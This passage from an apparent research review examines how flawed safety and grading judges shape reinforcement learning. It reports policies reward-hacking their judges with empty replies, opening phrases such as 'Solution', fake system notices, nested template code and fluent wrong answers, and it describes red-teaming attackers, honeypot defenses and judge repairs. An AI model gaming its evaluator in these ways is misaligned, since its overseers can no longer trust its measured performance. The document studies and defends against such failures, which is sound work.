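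To predict such failures, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations of known quality and showed them to each judge in pairs. The *selection error* is how often the judge prefers the worse explanation, with ties counting as half. A judge that always ranks the pair correctly scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. Where the table gives two values for true quality, they come from separate runs.

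| What the flawed judge does | Selection error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only whether the named features are enough | 0.21 | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Ignores irrelevant features in the explanation | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.14 | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.31 | 0.64 |
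| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.03 | 0.84 and 0.81 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the rule | 0.88 and 0.84 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.09 (on training tasks) | 0.87 |

The random errors in this table did as much damage as padding, which seems to contradict the other experiments. But each explanation involves ten features, so a judge that misreads 15% of features gets something wrong in about 80% of explanations. The damage from random errors was also easier to see, because the measured reward ended below the true quality, whereas padding pushed it far above. A developer would probably investigate the low reward but take the inflated one as a sign of success.

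Selection error alone doesn't identify the type of failure, so the audit also records whether the judge scores explanations too high or too low on average, and a short trial run shows how often all answers in a group get the same reward. Judges that misranked explanations led to padding when they scored them too high, and to less learning when they scored them too low. The judge that checked only the decision soon gave every answer the same reward, so the model learned nothing in 137 of its 150 steps. Judges that ranked explanations nearly correctly did little or no harm, even when their scores were wrong.

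At the start of training, the language-model judge gave an average score of 0.884 to explanations worth 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the model to exploit the judge. But the audit found few ranking errors, and the trained model matched those trained with the exact judge, though only in a single run.

The researchers fitted the relationship between audit and damage after the first set of runs had finished training, so it was not a prediction. They audited the judges before the replication runs, and the same types of failure appeared again. Padding reduced true quality in all ten of those runs, clearly in seven. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The audit seems better at predicting the type of failure than its size. It also needs examples whose true quality is known,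 which for a safety judge would mean careful human labels.

### Do undeserved or withheld rewards cost more?

The studies disagree about whether undeserved or withheld rewards do more damage. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, undeserved rewards did more damage at the same $J$ (14.6% of problems solved, against 16.0% with withheld rewards). Arunkumar and colleagues report that Mitsuhashi and colleagues found the opposite on school mathematics. In Egashira and colleagues' random-error tests, Qwen lost slightly more from undeserved rewards, and OLMo lost much more from withheld ones.

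Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues as advising developers to avoid undeserved rewards first, but the revised version of that paper no longer supports the advice. The grader errors in its experiment affected whole groups at once. With such errors, swapping the rates of undeserved and wrongly withheld rewards leaves the distribution of learning signals unchanged, so the experiment can't show which kind of error does more harm.

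Part of the disagreement may come from how often each model succeeds. By the formula $J/\sigma$, random undeserved rewards do more harm than random withheld ones when the success rate is below 50%, and less harm when it is above. Rad and colleagues' model solved only about a fifth of its problems, so undeserved rewards should have hurt it more, as they did. If the models in the school mathematics study solved more than half of theirs, the formula would explain that result too. But Qwen ended up solving over 80% of its sums and still lost slightly more from undeserved rewards, so the formula doesn't explain everything.

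When errors are consistent, the evidence more clearly suggests that undeserved rewards do more harm than wrongly withheld ones, because a model can seek out undeserved rewards and can often avoid behavior that is wrongly denied reward. Arunkumar and colleagues found that judges that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as judges that scored too low, for the same amount of misranking. In their replication the ratio was 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

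Withheld rewards probably do more harm in safety training than in arithmetic. A sum done in Chinese is still correct, but a target model that refuses requests to avoid false alarms becomes less useful.

### What must hold for safety training

These results carry over only if a safety judge errs consistently on some feature of the output that the model can control, and the model already produces outputs with that feature. The audits of judges on harmful stories suggest that both conditions often hold.

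The exploited behavior must also earn more reward than the alternatives, and here a target differs most from the arithmetic models. Those models began by getting about one sum in five right, so a trigger that was always rewarded earned roughly five times as much as an honest attempt. A target can usually refuse, and in the worked example a harmless answer earned slightly more than disguised harm. That advantage can disappear if the system penalizes refusals or the target almost never refuses.

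The attacker's situation is much more like that of the arithmetic models, because once the target is well trained, false alarms can become the attacker's best source of reward. A collapse like the one with "python" therefore seems more likely in the attacker than in the target.

In Lee and colleagues' runs with plain 1-or-0 rewards, the target's behavior fit this pattern. Responses that their judge confidently passed but other automated judges rated harmful became more common, though they stayed rare.

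## Which of a real judge's blind spots does training find?

In most of the experiments with consistent errors, researchers built the flaw into the judge, for example by making it reward any answer containing "python". A real judge has flaws that nobody chose, possibly thousands, and a training run may exploit only one or two. A developer who discovers that a judge accepts some odd string therefore doesn't know whether the model in training will ever use it. Nearly all the evidence on which flaws training exploits comes from mathematics, and none of the training runs described here used a safety judge.

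### Why learned judges have blind spots

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that networks with excellent test scores failed on examples that people couldn't tell apart from ordinary ones. It suggested that such inputs are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to nearly every ordinary input. A judge with the same problem could do very well in an audit even though most of the answers it grades could be changed slightly to make it fail.

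In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behavior of networks, which lets tiny changes to thousands of input values add up to a large change in the output. They also trained a network on such examples, an early form of adversarial training, and its test error fell. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples arise because classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right label but break under small changes. For a judge of mathematics, a tidy layout might be such a pattern, because correct solutions often have one.

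Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025). Gorton and Lewis suggest the cause is interference between features, which occurs because networks store more features than they have dimensions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarial training makes a network drop its brittle features, which leaves fewer to fit into the same dimensions.

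A policy in training can find a judge's blind spots by chance. It writes many varied answers, and the judge occasionally accepts a bad one. The update makes similar answers a little more likely, so the next batch contains more of them and the judge rewards them again. The policy need not intend to deceive the judge, and it has no access to the judge's weights, which an attacker could use to compute an adversarial example.

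Training can find a blind spot only if the policy writes an answer that triggers it. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) compared the perplexity of two kinds of string that fool judges. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. Strings computed from a model's weights had perplexities of a million or more, so a policy would practically never write them. But many strings with perplexities between 1 and 100 also fooled judges, and a policy could easily write those.

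### The earlier version of the problem

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is trained too far against a learned reward. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained policies to score well on the smaller models. As training went on, a policy's score from the smaller model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose at first and then fell, a decline called *over-optimization*.

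For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of the KL divergence). The curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and beyond that point further training makes the policy worse. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true score peaked later and higher. A larger policy did not over-optimize more than a smaller one, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

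The curve describes the average damage from all of a judge's flaws together. It doesn't identify which flaw the policy will exploit.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this before training. Their judges compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct answer, yet some of them accept answers that contain no mathematics at all, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". A pattern like this can spread only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Suppose the policy writes $N$ answers in each training step, a share $p$ of them fit the pattern, and the judge accepts the pattern with probability $a$. The pattern's *exposure* is then

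$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot a$$

This is the number of undeserved rewards the pattern can expect to earn in each step at the start of training.

In one of their runs, the policy wrote 256 answers per step and two patterns competed:

| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that "advanced algorithms" have confirmed the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
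| Claims that the answer can be proven, but gives no proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

The policy exploited the claim about algorithms first, from step 60, even though the judge accepted the empty proof at a higher rate. The claim had the higher exposure (256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3). The prediction recorded before training was step 82, with a range from 44 to 153. In two other runs with the same judge, the policy could exploit either the empty proof or a fake system notice. It wrote the notice more often, but the judge accepted the notice only 30% of the time, and training found the empty proof both times.

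#### The 36 main runs

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges, 14 patterns and one policy model, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. To vary how often the policy wrote each pattern independently of how often the judges accepted it, the researchers planted each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples used to fine-tune the policy before reinforcement learning. They rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every pattern received every dose. Three control runs had no planted patterns.

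A pattern counted as exploited when wrong, accepted answers of that kind rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12, the pattern with the highest acceptance rate in 6, and the pattern the policy wrote most often in 2. In five runs, the pattern exploited first had the highest product of the two rates but led on neither. Patterns with higher exposure were also exploited sooner. On the fitted curve, exploitation occurs at about step 90 for an exposure of 3 and about step 45 for an exposure of 6.

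The 12 runs are not fully independent because they share three starting policies. But Lyu and colleagues also trained six policies with separate starting points and only two planted patterns each, and exposure identified the exploited pattern in all six. Acceptance rates also separated exploited from unexploited patterns well, with an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Exposure is better mainly at identifying which of several frequently accepted patterns a policy will exploit.

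Overall accuracy was a misleading guide to which judge the policy would exploit. The fine-tuned judge had an accuracy of 97.9% on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original model. On hard problems, however, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

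Blocking a single loophole achieved little. In two further runs, the researchers repeated earlier runs but automatically rejected the pattern that had won. The policy exploited another pattern, only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. In two more runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest acceptance rate, and the original winner won again. Exposure predicted the winner in three of these four runs, while acceptance rate predicted it in none.

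### Exploitation happened only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues used two sets of problems. Before training, the policy solved the hard ones in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. When patterns were planted, the policy exploited them in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones, although some patterns on the easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4.

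Much of the difference arises because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers at the start, so an accepted exploit was often the only rewarded answer in its group. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two thirds, and an exploit received no more reward than the correct answers around it. An accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

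More precisely, a pattern gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. If $q$ is the average acceptance rate, the push toward the pattern is roughly proportional to

$$p\,\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The difference $a-q$ plays the same role here as $J$ did for random errors. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, with an AUROC of 0.993. It also explains the one failed prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. Exposure predicted the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time, but the judge also accepted 26% of ordinary answers, so the notice added almost no reward.

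The same formula explains why the first exploit doesn't always last. As an exploit spreads, $q$ rises toward that exploit's acceptance rate, and then only a pattern the judge accepts even more often can gain. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern overtook the first 10, 20 and 130 steps later. The second pattern's exposure before training was only 0.9 to 1.5. Initial exposure therefore predicts the first exploit much better than the one a long run ends with.

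The experiment's main weakness is that the patterns were planted. Before planting, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled answers fit any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given an exposure below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern exploited first, and the control runs showed no exploitation. The policy was also small, the tasks were mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the detectors recognized only patterns already known from earlier work. The results are strong evidence about which of several available loopholes a policy exploits first, but they provide little evidence about how often a policy finds one unaided.

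### Judges that failed with nothing planted

Other training runs show that policies do find loopholes unaided. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that was discovered when a training run on reasoning problems collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write an opening such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." and then stop. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these replies correct even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

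Zhao and colleagues then tested various judges on five sets of questions, using ten replies of this sort, some just a single punctuation mark. The last column shows each judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers, measured by kappa.

| Judge | Empty replies accepted, on average | Worst reply and question set | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 81% | 95% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% | 0.88 |
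| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% | 0.80 |

A judge's agreement with people barely indicates whether it has this problem. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did but accepted more than four times as many empty replies. It also did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter model in its family. Newer judges vary just as much. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 85% of problems but almost never accepted the other test strings, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 1.5% of problems.

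#### Half of ten runs collapsed

Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy with half a billion parameters on competition mathematics, using Qwen3-30B as the judge. Each of their ten runs produced 8,000 answers. Five runs collapsed, which they defined as at least 200 answers earning undeserved rewards. The mean was 655 undeserved rewards per run, but a few bad runs raised it, and the median was 168. On school mathematics, three of ten runs collapsed, and in one of them 5,629 answers earned undeserved rewards. Across both kinds of problem, 88% of the undeserved rewards went to empty answers.

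A comparison of three judges suggests that acceptance rates alone are a poor guide to which blind spots training finds. Each judge was tested on a large collection of strings before training.

| Judge | Competition problems on which at least one test string worked | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 |
| Omni-Judge | 99% | none |
| General-Verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 |

Omni-Judge looked extremely vulnerable, but most of the strings that fooled it imitated the hidden markers that separate turns in a chat, and the small policy never wrote such strings. General-Verifier looked safe because the test strings had come from tests on other models, and none of them could have revealed the flaw that training found. The policy's answers were often cut off before the end, and when General-Verifier graded one of these, it would make up the missing result in its reasoning and then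 approve it. About half of the answers in each run earned an undeserved reward this way.

A larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, relied less on the judge's mistakes and solved more problems. Three runs against Qwen3-30B had 96, 164 and 191 undeserved rewards, and none met the researchers' definition of a collapse.

#### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) saw a similar failure with an agent in *Gaia2*, a benchmark from Meta. The agent works in a simulated phone with email, messages and a calendar. When the agent changes something, a program compares that action with a reference solution. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent answered, and a language model judges free text such as the content of a message.

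During reinforcement learning, the agent learned to exploit the language model judge on search tasks, where the only action that counts is the final message to the user, by putting increasingly complicated code into that message. In the published example, the user wants to know which contact appears in the most calendar events. The agent's reply introduces the result but then gives a long string of nested template commands instead of the name. The message contains no useful information, but it overwhelmed the judge, which accepted it.

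Froger and colleagues had tested the program with altered versions of the reference solutions, some still correct and others not. They point out that such tests catch only behavior somebody anticipated, and that the altered solutions may not resemble what an agent does.

#### Wrong answers that look right

The exploits described so far are easy to spot once somebody reads the outputs. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a kind that is harder to spot. Wang trained two small policies against eight judges, in 12 combinations. The judges saw a school mathematics problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows three results for the smaller policy, which has half a billion parameters.

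| Judge | New answers accepted, before and after training | Answers that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

Average accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points in any combination, so these runs lacked the initial improvement that Gao and colleagues had seen. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy rose by about five points, so the judges were at least part of the reason for its weaker results. The smaller policy made no clear progress even with correct rewards.

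The accepted mistakes were mostly fluent solutions that contained an error. In one, which the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

This happened without planted patterns partly because undeserved rewards were common from the start. At first, about three quarters of the smaller policy's sampled answers were wrong, and the Qwen2.5-3B judge accepted roughly a quarter of those, so about a fifth of all answers earned an undeserved reward. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, planted patterns took over from a starting rate as low as 0.75%. Their judges could compare an ordinary wrong answer with the correct one and usually rejected it. Wang's judges had no correct answer to compare against, and safety judges usually don't either.

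### What the repairs left

The most common fix is to retrain the judge on examples it misjudged. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty replies on average and 2.9% in the worst case. Its verdicts still matched human verdicts as closely as GPT-4o's did, so it had not simply become stricter.

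Li, Wu and Liu later tested that judge with their larger collection of strings. At least one string worked on about 2% of the questions in two of the four sets and on 9% to 10% in the other two. The test is demanding, because one success among hundreds of strings counts against the judge. But the original ten replies had almost no effect in the same test, so the repair protected the judge better against those replies than against similar strings.

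After the researchers retrained their own judge, Qwen3-30B, it gave far fewer undeserved rewards in reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, the mean number fell from 655 to 42 per run, and none of the ten runs collapsed. Approvals of empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74 across both kinds of mathematics, although the policy had found that exploit on its own. About 12% of the rewards on competition mathematics were still undeserved, down from 48%. When the researchers collected 3,954 new strings and tested the retrained judge again, at least one string worked on about 10% of questions, compared with only 0.4% for an earlier set of unfamiliar strings.

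The variety of the examples can matter more than their number. When Li, Wu and Liu retrained Omni-Judge on 265 strings, it stopped accepting them, but strings collected from other families of models still worked on 32% of questions, slightly more than before. Two kinds of string made up most of the training set. Retraining on the same strings with equal weight for each of the nine kinds lowered the figure to 10%.

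Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, applied this sort of repair to reward models, which give a score instead of a yes or no. The flaws they found differed between models. One gave high scores to replies that only repeated the question, another to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. They added about 1,000 bad replies to the training data, each paired with a better one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their own attack no longer worked.

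Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. In a test where the true score was known, their best result was only slightly better than before, so the repair mostly delayed the decline. The method also tripled the amount of computation, and it depends on a second reward model scoring the bad reply lower, so it misses flaws that both models share. Adding many more bad replies made the results worse, perhaps because the replies were too similar to each other.

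Froger and colleagues left their language model unchanged and added a check on the style of the agent's messages. They report that this prevented further exploitation in later experiments but give no counts. The final program agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts. Those attempts came from models working on the benchmark, so the agreement is weaker evidence of how accurately the program would judge an agent that trains against it for a long time.

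None of these repairs changes what the policy learned before the repair, which raises the separate problem of repairing judge and target together.

### What exposure would mean for a safety judge

None of these studies measured exposure for a safety judge, so the rest is inference. For a target, the exposure of a kind of harm would be the number of answers per step, times the share of answers containing it, times the judge's missed-harm rate for it. In the worked example with invented numbers, 2% of answers contained disguised harm and the judge missed 90% of it. With 256 answers per step, the exposure would be 4.6, higher than in the runs where the claim about algorithms took over.

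Training would still do little to make the target write more disguised harm, because the judge passes disguised harm at almost exactly the same rate as the target's answers overall, 90.4%, so $a-q$ is about zero. The same was true of the easy problems, where patterns with high exposure did not become more common.

A strong attack can turn an easy problem into a hard one, because when most answers are plainly harmful, an answer whose harm is disguised scores far above the average. Adversarial training selects attacks that currently succeed, so it keeps supplying such prompts.

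As the target improves, fewer of the attacker's attempts earn a reward, so its situation becomes more like the hard problems. Suppose 1% of its attempts draw out one of the useless answers on harmful topics that Simko and colleagues tested, and the judge flags 90% of those answers. The attacker would then collect 2.3 rewards per step of 256 attempts, slightly more than the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs.

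Based on these numbers, the first flaws to address in a safety judge may be those triggered by text that models already write. Stories and refusals followed by compliance could therefore matter a great deal, while a bizarre string that always fools the judge may never matter. Refusals followed by compliance became more common in one of Lee and colleagues' WildGuard runs, which fits this account, though nobody had measured their exposure beforehand. Such flaws may also spread further, since *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that an exploit tied to a form carries over to new problems, while one tied to a particular answer stays within the training problems.

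Estimating exposure for safety would be harder than for mathematics. Lyu and colleagues could check thousands of answers automatically, whereas identifying harmful answers requires careful human labeling. Their cutoff for exploitation, about two undeserved rewards per step, comes from one small policy and probably won't carry over. The estimate would also go out of date quickly. *EvoRS* (2026) concludes from earlier work that researchers should test a judge on the answers a policy produces during training as well as on a fixed set. The problems stayed the same in Lyu and colleagues' runs, but an attacker in training keeps changing the prompts, which changes how often the target answers in a form that the judge misreads.

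## Does the trained model inherit the judge's blind spots?

A target can inherit a judge's blind spot in two ways. Training may fail to remove the harm that the judge misses, as in the worked example, where disguised harm outlasted plain harm, or it may teach the target to produce more of that harm because the judge rewards it. Finding missed harm in the trained model is enough to show that some of it survived, but showing that training increased it requires measuring it before and after training with something more accurate than the judge.

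Safety projects have rarely done that. Lee and colleagues came closest, but their human labels covered only the end of training. Other projects each give partial evidence about what the target inherits. They have tried to repair the judge, to make the target's remaining failures less dangerous, or to test the trained target with a different judge.

### Repairing the judge before the target

The system in *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is designed around the possibility that the judge and the target fail together. The target was Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, and a 4-billion-parameter reward model supplied its rewards. The attacker builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a forensics expert wants a realistic deepfake for a courtroom demonstration. The attacker also writes a harmful answer and a safe answer to each prompt.

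The system then tests both models. A separate language model, acting as judge, scores the target's answer from 0 (a complete refusal) to 5. The reward model scores the answers that the attacker wrote. Liang and colleagues distinguish three types of failure:

- In a reward-model failure, the reward model gives a high score to a harmful answer that the target would not have written itself.
- In a target failure, the target writes a harmful answer, but the reward model gives it a low score.
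- In a joint failure, the target writes a harmful answer and the reward model gives it a high score.

A joint failure is an exploitable blind spot. A reward-model failure is a blind spot that the target doesn't trigger yet but might once training changes its outputs.

The reward model trains first, on the reward-model failures and joint failures, and learns to score the safe answer above the harmful one. The target then trains with a variant of GRPO on the prompts that led to target failures and joint failures, using rewards from the repaired reward model. If the target trained first, the flawed reward model would keep rewarding some of the harm that the system had just found. Both steps also use ordinary helpfulness data and harmless requests that look harmful, to limit over-refusal.

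The table compares several versions of the repair. Here, StrongREJECT refers to the project's set of harmful requests, not its grader of the same name.

| What the researchers repaired | Attack data | Safe answers on StrongREJECT | Safe answers on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 79% | 75% |
| Target only | 3,000 ARES prompts | 94% | 86% |
| Reward model and target | 2,000 ARES samples | – | 91% |
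| Reward model and target | 4,000 ARES samples | 97% | 95% |
| Reward model and target | ARES attacks sampled uniformly | 91% | 88% |
| Reward model and target | 10,800 general safety examples | 94% | 88% |

Repairing both models worked better than repairing only the target, but it also used more data (4,000 prompts rather than 3,000). The extra data probably doesn't explain the gap on HarmBench, because repairing both models with only 2,000 samples gave 91%. On StrongREJECT the gap is three points, and the paper gives no error ranges, so that gap could easily be noise.

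The last two rows suggest that repairing the reward model isn't enough. Repairing both models with general safety examples, or with attacks that didn't concentrate on known weaknesses, gave 88% on HarmBench, barely better than repairing the target alone with well-chosen attacks. The choice of attacks seems to matter about as much as the extra repair. This fits the evidence from mathematics, where fixing one flaw did little if the policy could exploit another.

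Liang and colleagues also tested the reward model on the RewardBench benchmark. On a subset of adversarial instructions, its accuracy rose from 79% to 95%. On harmless requests that look harmful, it fell from 95% to 93%. The gain is good evidence that the reward model lost some of its blind spots, because the benchmark's labels didn't come from the judge that had selected the model's training data.

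### What the fall from 63.5% to 4.3% leaves open

After the repair, Liang and colleagues attacked the system again, and the share of attempts that found a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The system had clearly stopped failing in most of the ways that ARES looks for. But if the judge misses some kind of harm in the target's answers, it passes answers containing that harm in both rounds. The failure rate could therefore have fallen just as far even if that harm were as common as before.

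The paper argues that there is no circularity, because the judge is used only in discovery and the target trains against the repaired reward model. This blocks the most direct route to reward hacking, since the judge's scores are not part of the target's reward. But the judge decides which of the target's answers count as failures, and only those can be used to repair the reward model. The paper also scores the safety benchmarks with the same kind of judge and the same prompt, so a harm that this judge misses can go unrepaired and also go undetected in the final test.

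A second grader can remove attacks earlier. The system keeps only the attacker's prompts that the classifier ShieldGemma labels harmful. The attacker is instructed to write prompts that look innocent, so this filter may discard some of the best-disguised attacks before they reach the target.

Liang and colleagues checked the judge on 100 random outputs from the discovery phase. Three security researchers agreed with all of its "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with 98% and 97%, respectively. However, the paper doesn't say how many of the 100 verdicts were "safe". If 40 were, the judge's true error rate on "safe" verdicts could still be about 7%, even with no errors in the sample. The repaired target gets a "safe" verdict on 95% of HarmBench requests. If 5% of those verdicts were wrong, the true rate of unsafe answers would be about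 10%, twice the measured rate.

The sample also came from the target before its repair, when obvious harm was presumably common. The judge may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining harm than it missed in the sample, as in the worked example. A hundred labels from the repaired target would have been more informative.

This judge's scoring rule makes inherited harm less likely. Only a complete refusal scores 0, and any higher score counts as unsafe. A harmful story would therefore get through only if the judge scored it as a refusal, whereas a judge that looks for usable instructions might let it through. The drawback is that vague or harmless answers can also count as unsafe, which encourages refusal. The share of harmless XSTest requests that the target refused rose only from 7% to 10%, but it reached 19% when the researchers left out the harmless training requests that look harmful.

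An older project used a measure that depended less on the judge's own verdicts. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research trained a classifier to block story continuations in which somebody gets injured. People searched for injuries that the classifier missed, sometimes with a tool that helped them edit the text, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these misses. After retraining, the time people needed to find a new miss rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

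Those times show that the repair helped and that blind spots remained. ARES's 4.3% can't show remaining blind spots, because nobody looked for harm that the judge would miss. Ziegler and colleagues, though, used their classifier as a filter on a text generator and didn't train the generator against it, so their project is evidence about how hard a judge is to repair but not about what a target would inherit.

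### Training the target to fail uselessly

Simko and colleagues accept that some attacks will succeed and try to make the resulting answers useless to the attacker. Their *honeypots* are the useless answers on harmful topics described earlier, which standard judges flag almost as often as really harmful answers. The training aims to make both kinds of answer unlikely, with harmful answers less likely than honeypots. When an attack gets past the target's defenses, the target should then tend to give an answer that looks dangerous but doesn't work.

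The simplest version of the training has a penalty for each kind of answer. If $\text{CE}(y)$ measures how unlikely the target finds an answer $y$, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\ \tau - \text{CE}(y))^2$$

so it applies only while the answer is still more likely than a limit set by $\tau$. A further term compares a honeypot with a genuinely harmful answer to the same request:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_{\text{honeypot}}) - s(y_{\text{harmful}}) - m\,]\big)$$

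Here $s$ is the average log-probability per token, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $m$ is the desired gap and $\beta$ sets how sharply the term responds. The term is small when the target assigns a clearly higher likelihood to the honeypot than to the harmful answer. Other terms keep the target's behavior on harmless requests close to the original.

This training doesn't use a judge to reward the target. The honeypots come from a language model instructed to write useless answers, and the harmful answers come from an existing data set. A judge's blind spots therefore can't reach the target through a reward, although Simko and colleagues did use judges to choose among training settings.

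They then attacked the defended models with an attacker trained by GRPO, whose reward came from the StrongREJECT grader. The table includes three of the judges that scored the results. Each cell gives the attack success rate without honeypots, then with them. The *actionability judge* is a stronger model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, instructed to look for concrete, usable guidance. *Circuit breaking* is an existing defense that disrupts the internal activity associated with harmful answers.

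| Model and defense | StrongREJECT | WildGuard | Actionability judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, likelihood penalty | 69% → 41% | 97% → 93% | 58% → 32% |
| Llama-3 8B, circuit breaking | 25% → 34% | 98% → 96% | 13% → 20% |
| Qwen-3 8B, likelihood penalty | 63% → 43% | 90% → 81% | 60% → 39% |
| Qwen-3 8B, circuit breaking | 49% → 43% | 97% → 94% | 44% → 8% |

Honeypots helped in three of the four cases, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on the judge. For Qwen with circuit breaking, the attack success rate fell by four fifths as measured by the actionability judge and hardly at all as measured by WildGuard. Llama with circuit breaking got worse. The researchers had chosen its settings using a different kind of attack, and those settings didn't carry over to this one.

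The actionability judge's prompt tells it to classify honeypots as harmless, so human ratings are better evidence. Six safety researchers from outside the project rated how usable the Qwen models' answers were, on a scale from 0 to 4. Honeypots lowered the average from 2.4 to 1.7 with the likelihood penalty, and from 2.0 to 0.8 with circuit breaking. With circuit breaking, the share of refusals also rose from 25% to 57%, so part of the improvement was ordinary refusal.

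A developer who relied on one standard judge could easily have rejected a setting that helped. In a separate test, Simko and colleagues varied the strength of the term that favors honeypots. At the strongest setting, the HarmBench classifier rated 66% of attacks successful, up from 58% without the term, but the rate of usable harm measured by the actionability judge fell from about 34% to 29%. A mild setting lowered both rates, to 55% and 25%.

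Honeypots may protect less against an attacker who wants usable instructions and can recognize them. The GRPO attacker stops once it has a few answers that StrongREJECT scores as harmful. StrongREJECT flags 84% of honeypots, so a honeypot can end an attack that might otherwise have found a usable answer. Simko and colleagues also tried an attack that directly makes usable harmful answers more likely, regardless of how a judge would score them. There, honeypots raised the rate of usable harm in three of the four cases, for example from 52% to 68% for Llama with the likelihood penalty.

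### Which projects could have found an inherited blind spot?

A final test can find an inherited blind spot only if it examines the trained target and uses a human or automated grader that can detect what the training judge missed. The table compares five projects on this point, but their results are not directly comparable because the attacks and judges differ.

| Project | Judge in training | Judge in the final test | Human labels on the trained target | Check for over-refusal | Reported result |
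|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues (*MART*, 2023) | safety reward model | the same model | yes | general helpfulness only | unsafe answers 31% → 5% by the model, 17% → 8% by people |
| Paulus and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B or a modified Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | none reported | XSTest, WildJailbreak | HarmBench attacks on Qwen 32% → 5% |
| *Be Your Own Red Teamer* | language model scoring 1 to 5 | language-model judge | none reported | OR-Bench | GCG attacks on Qwen 85% → 2% |
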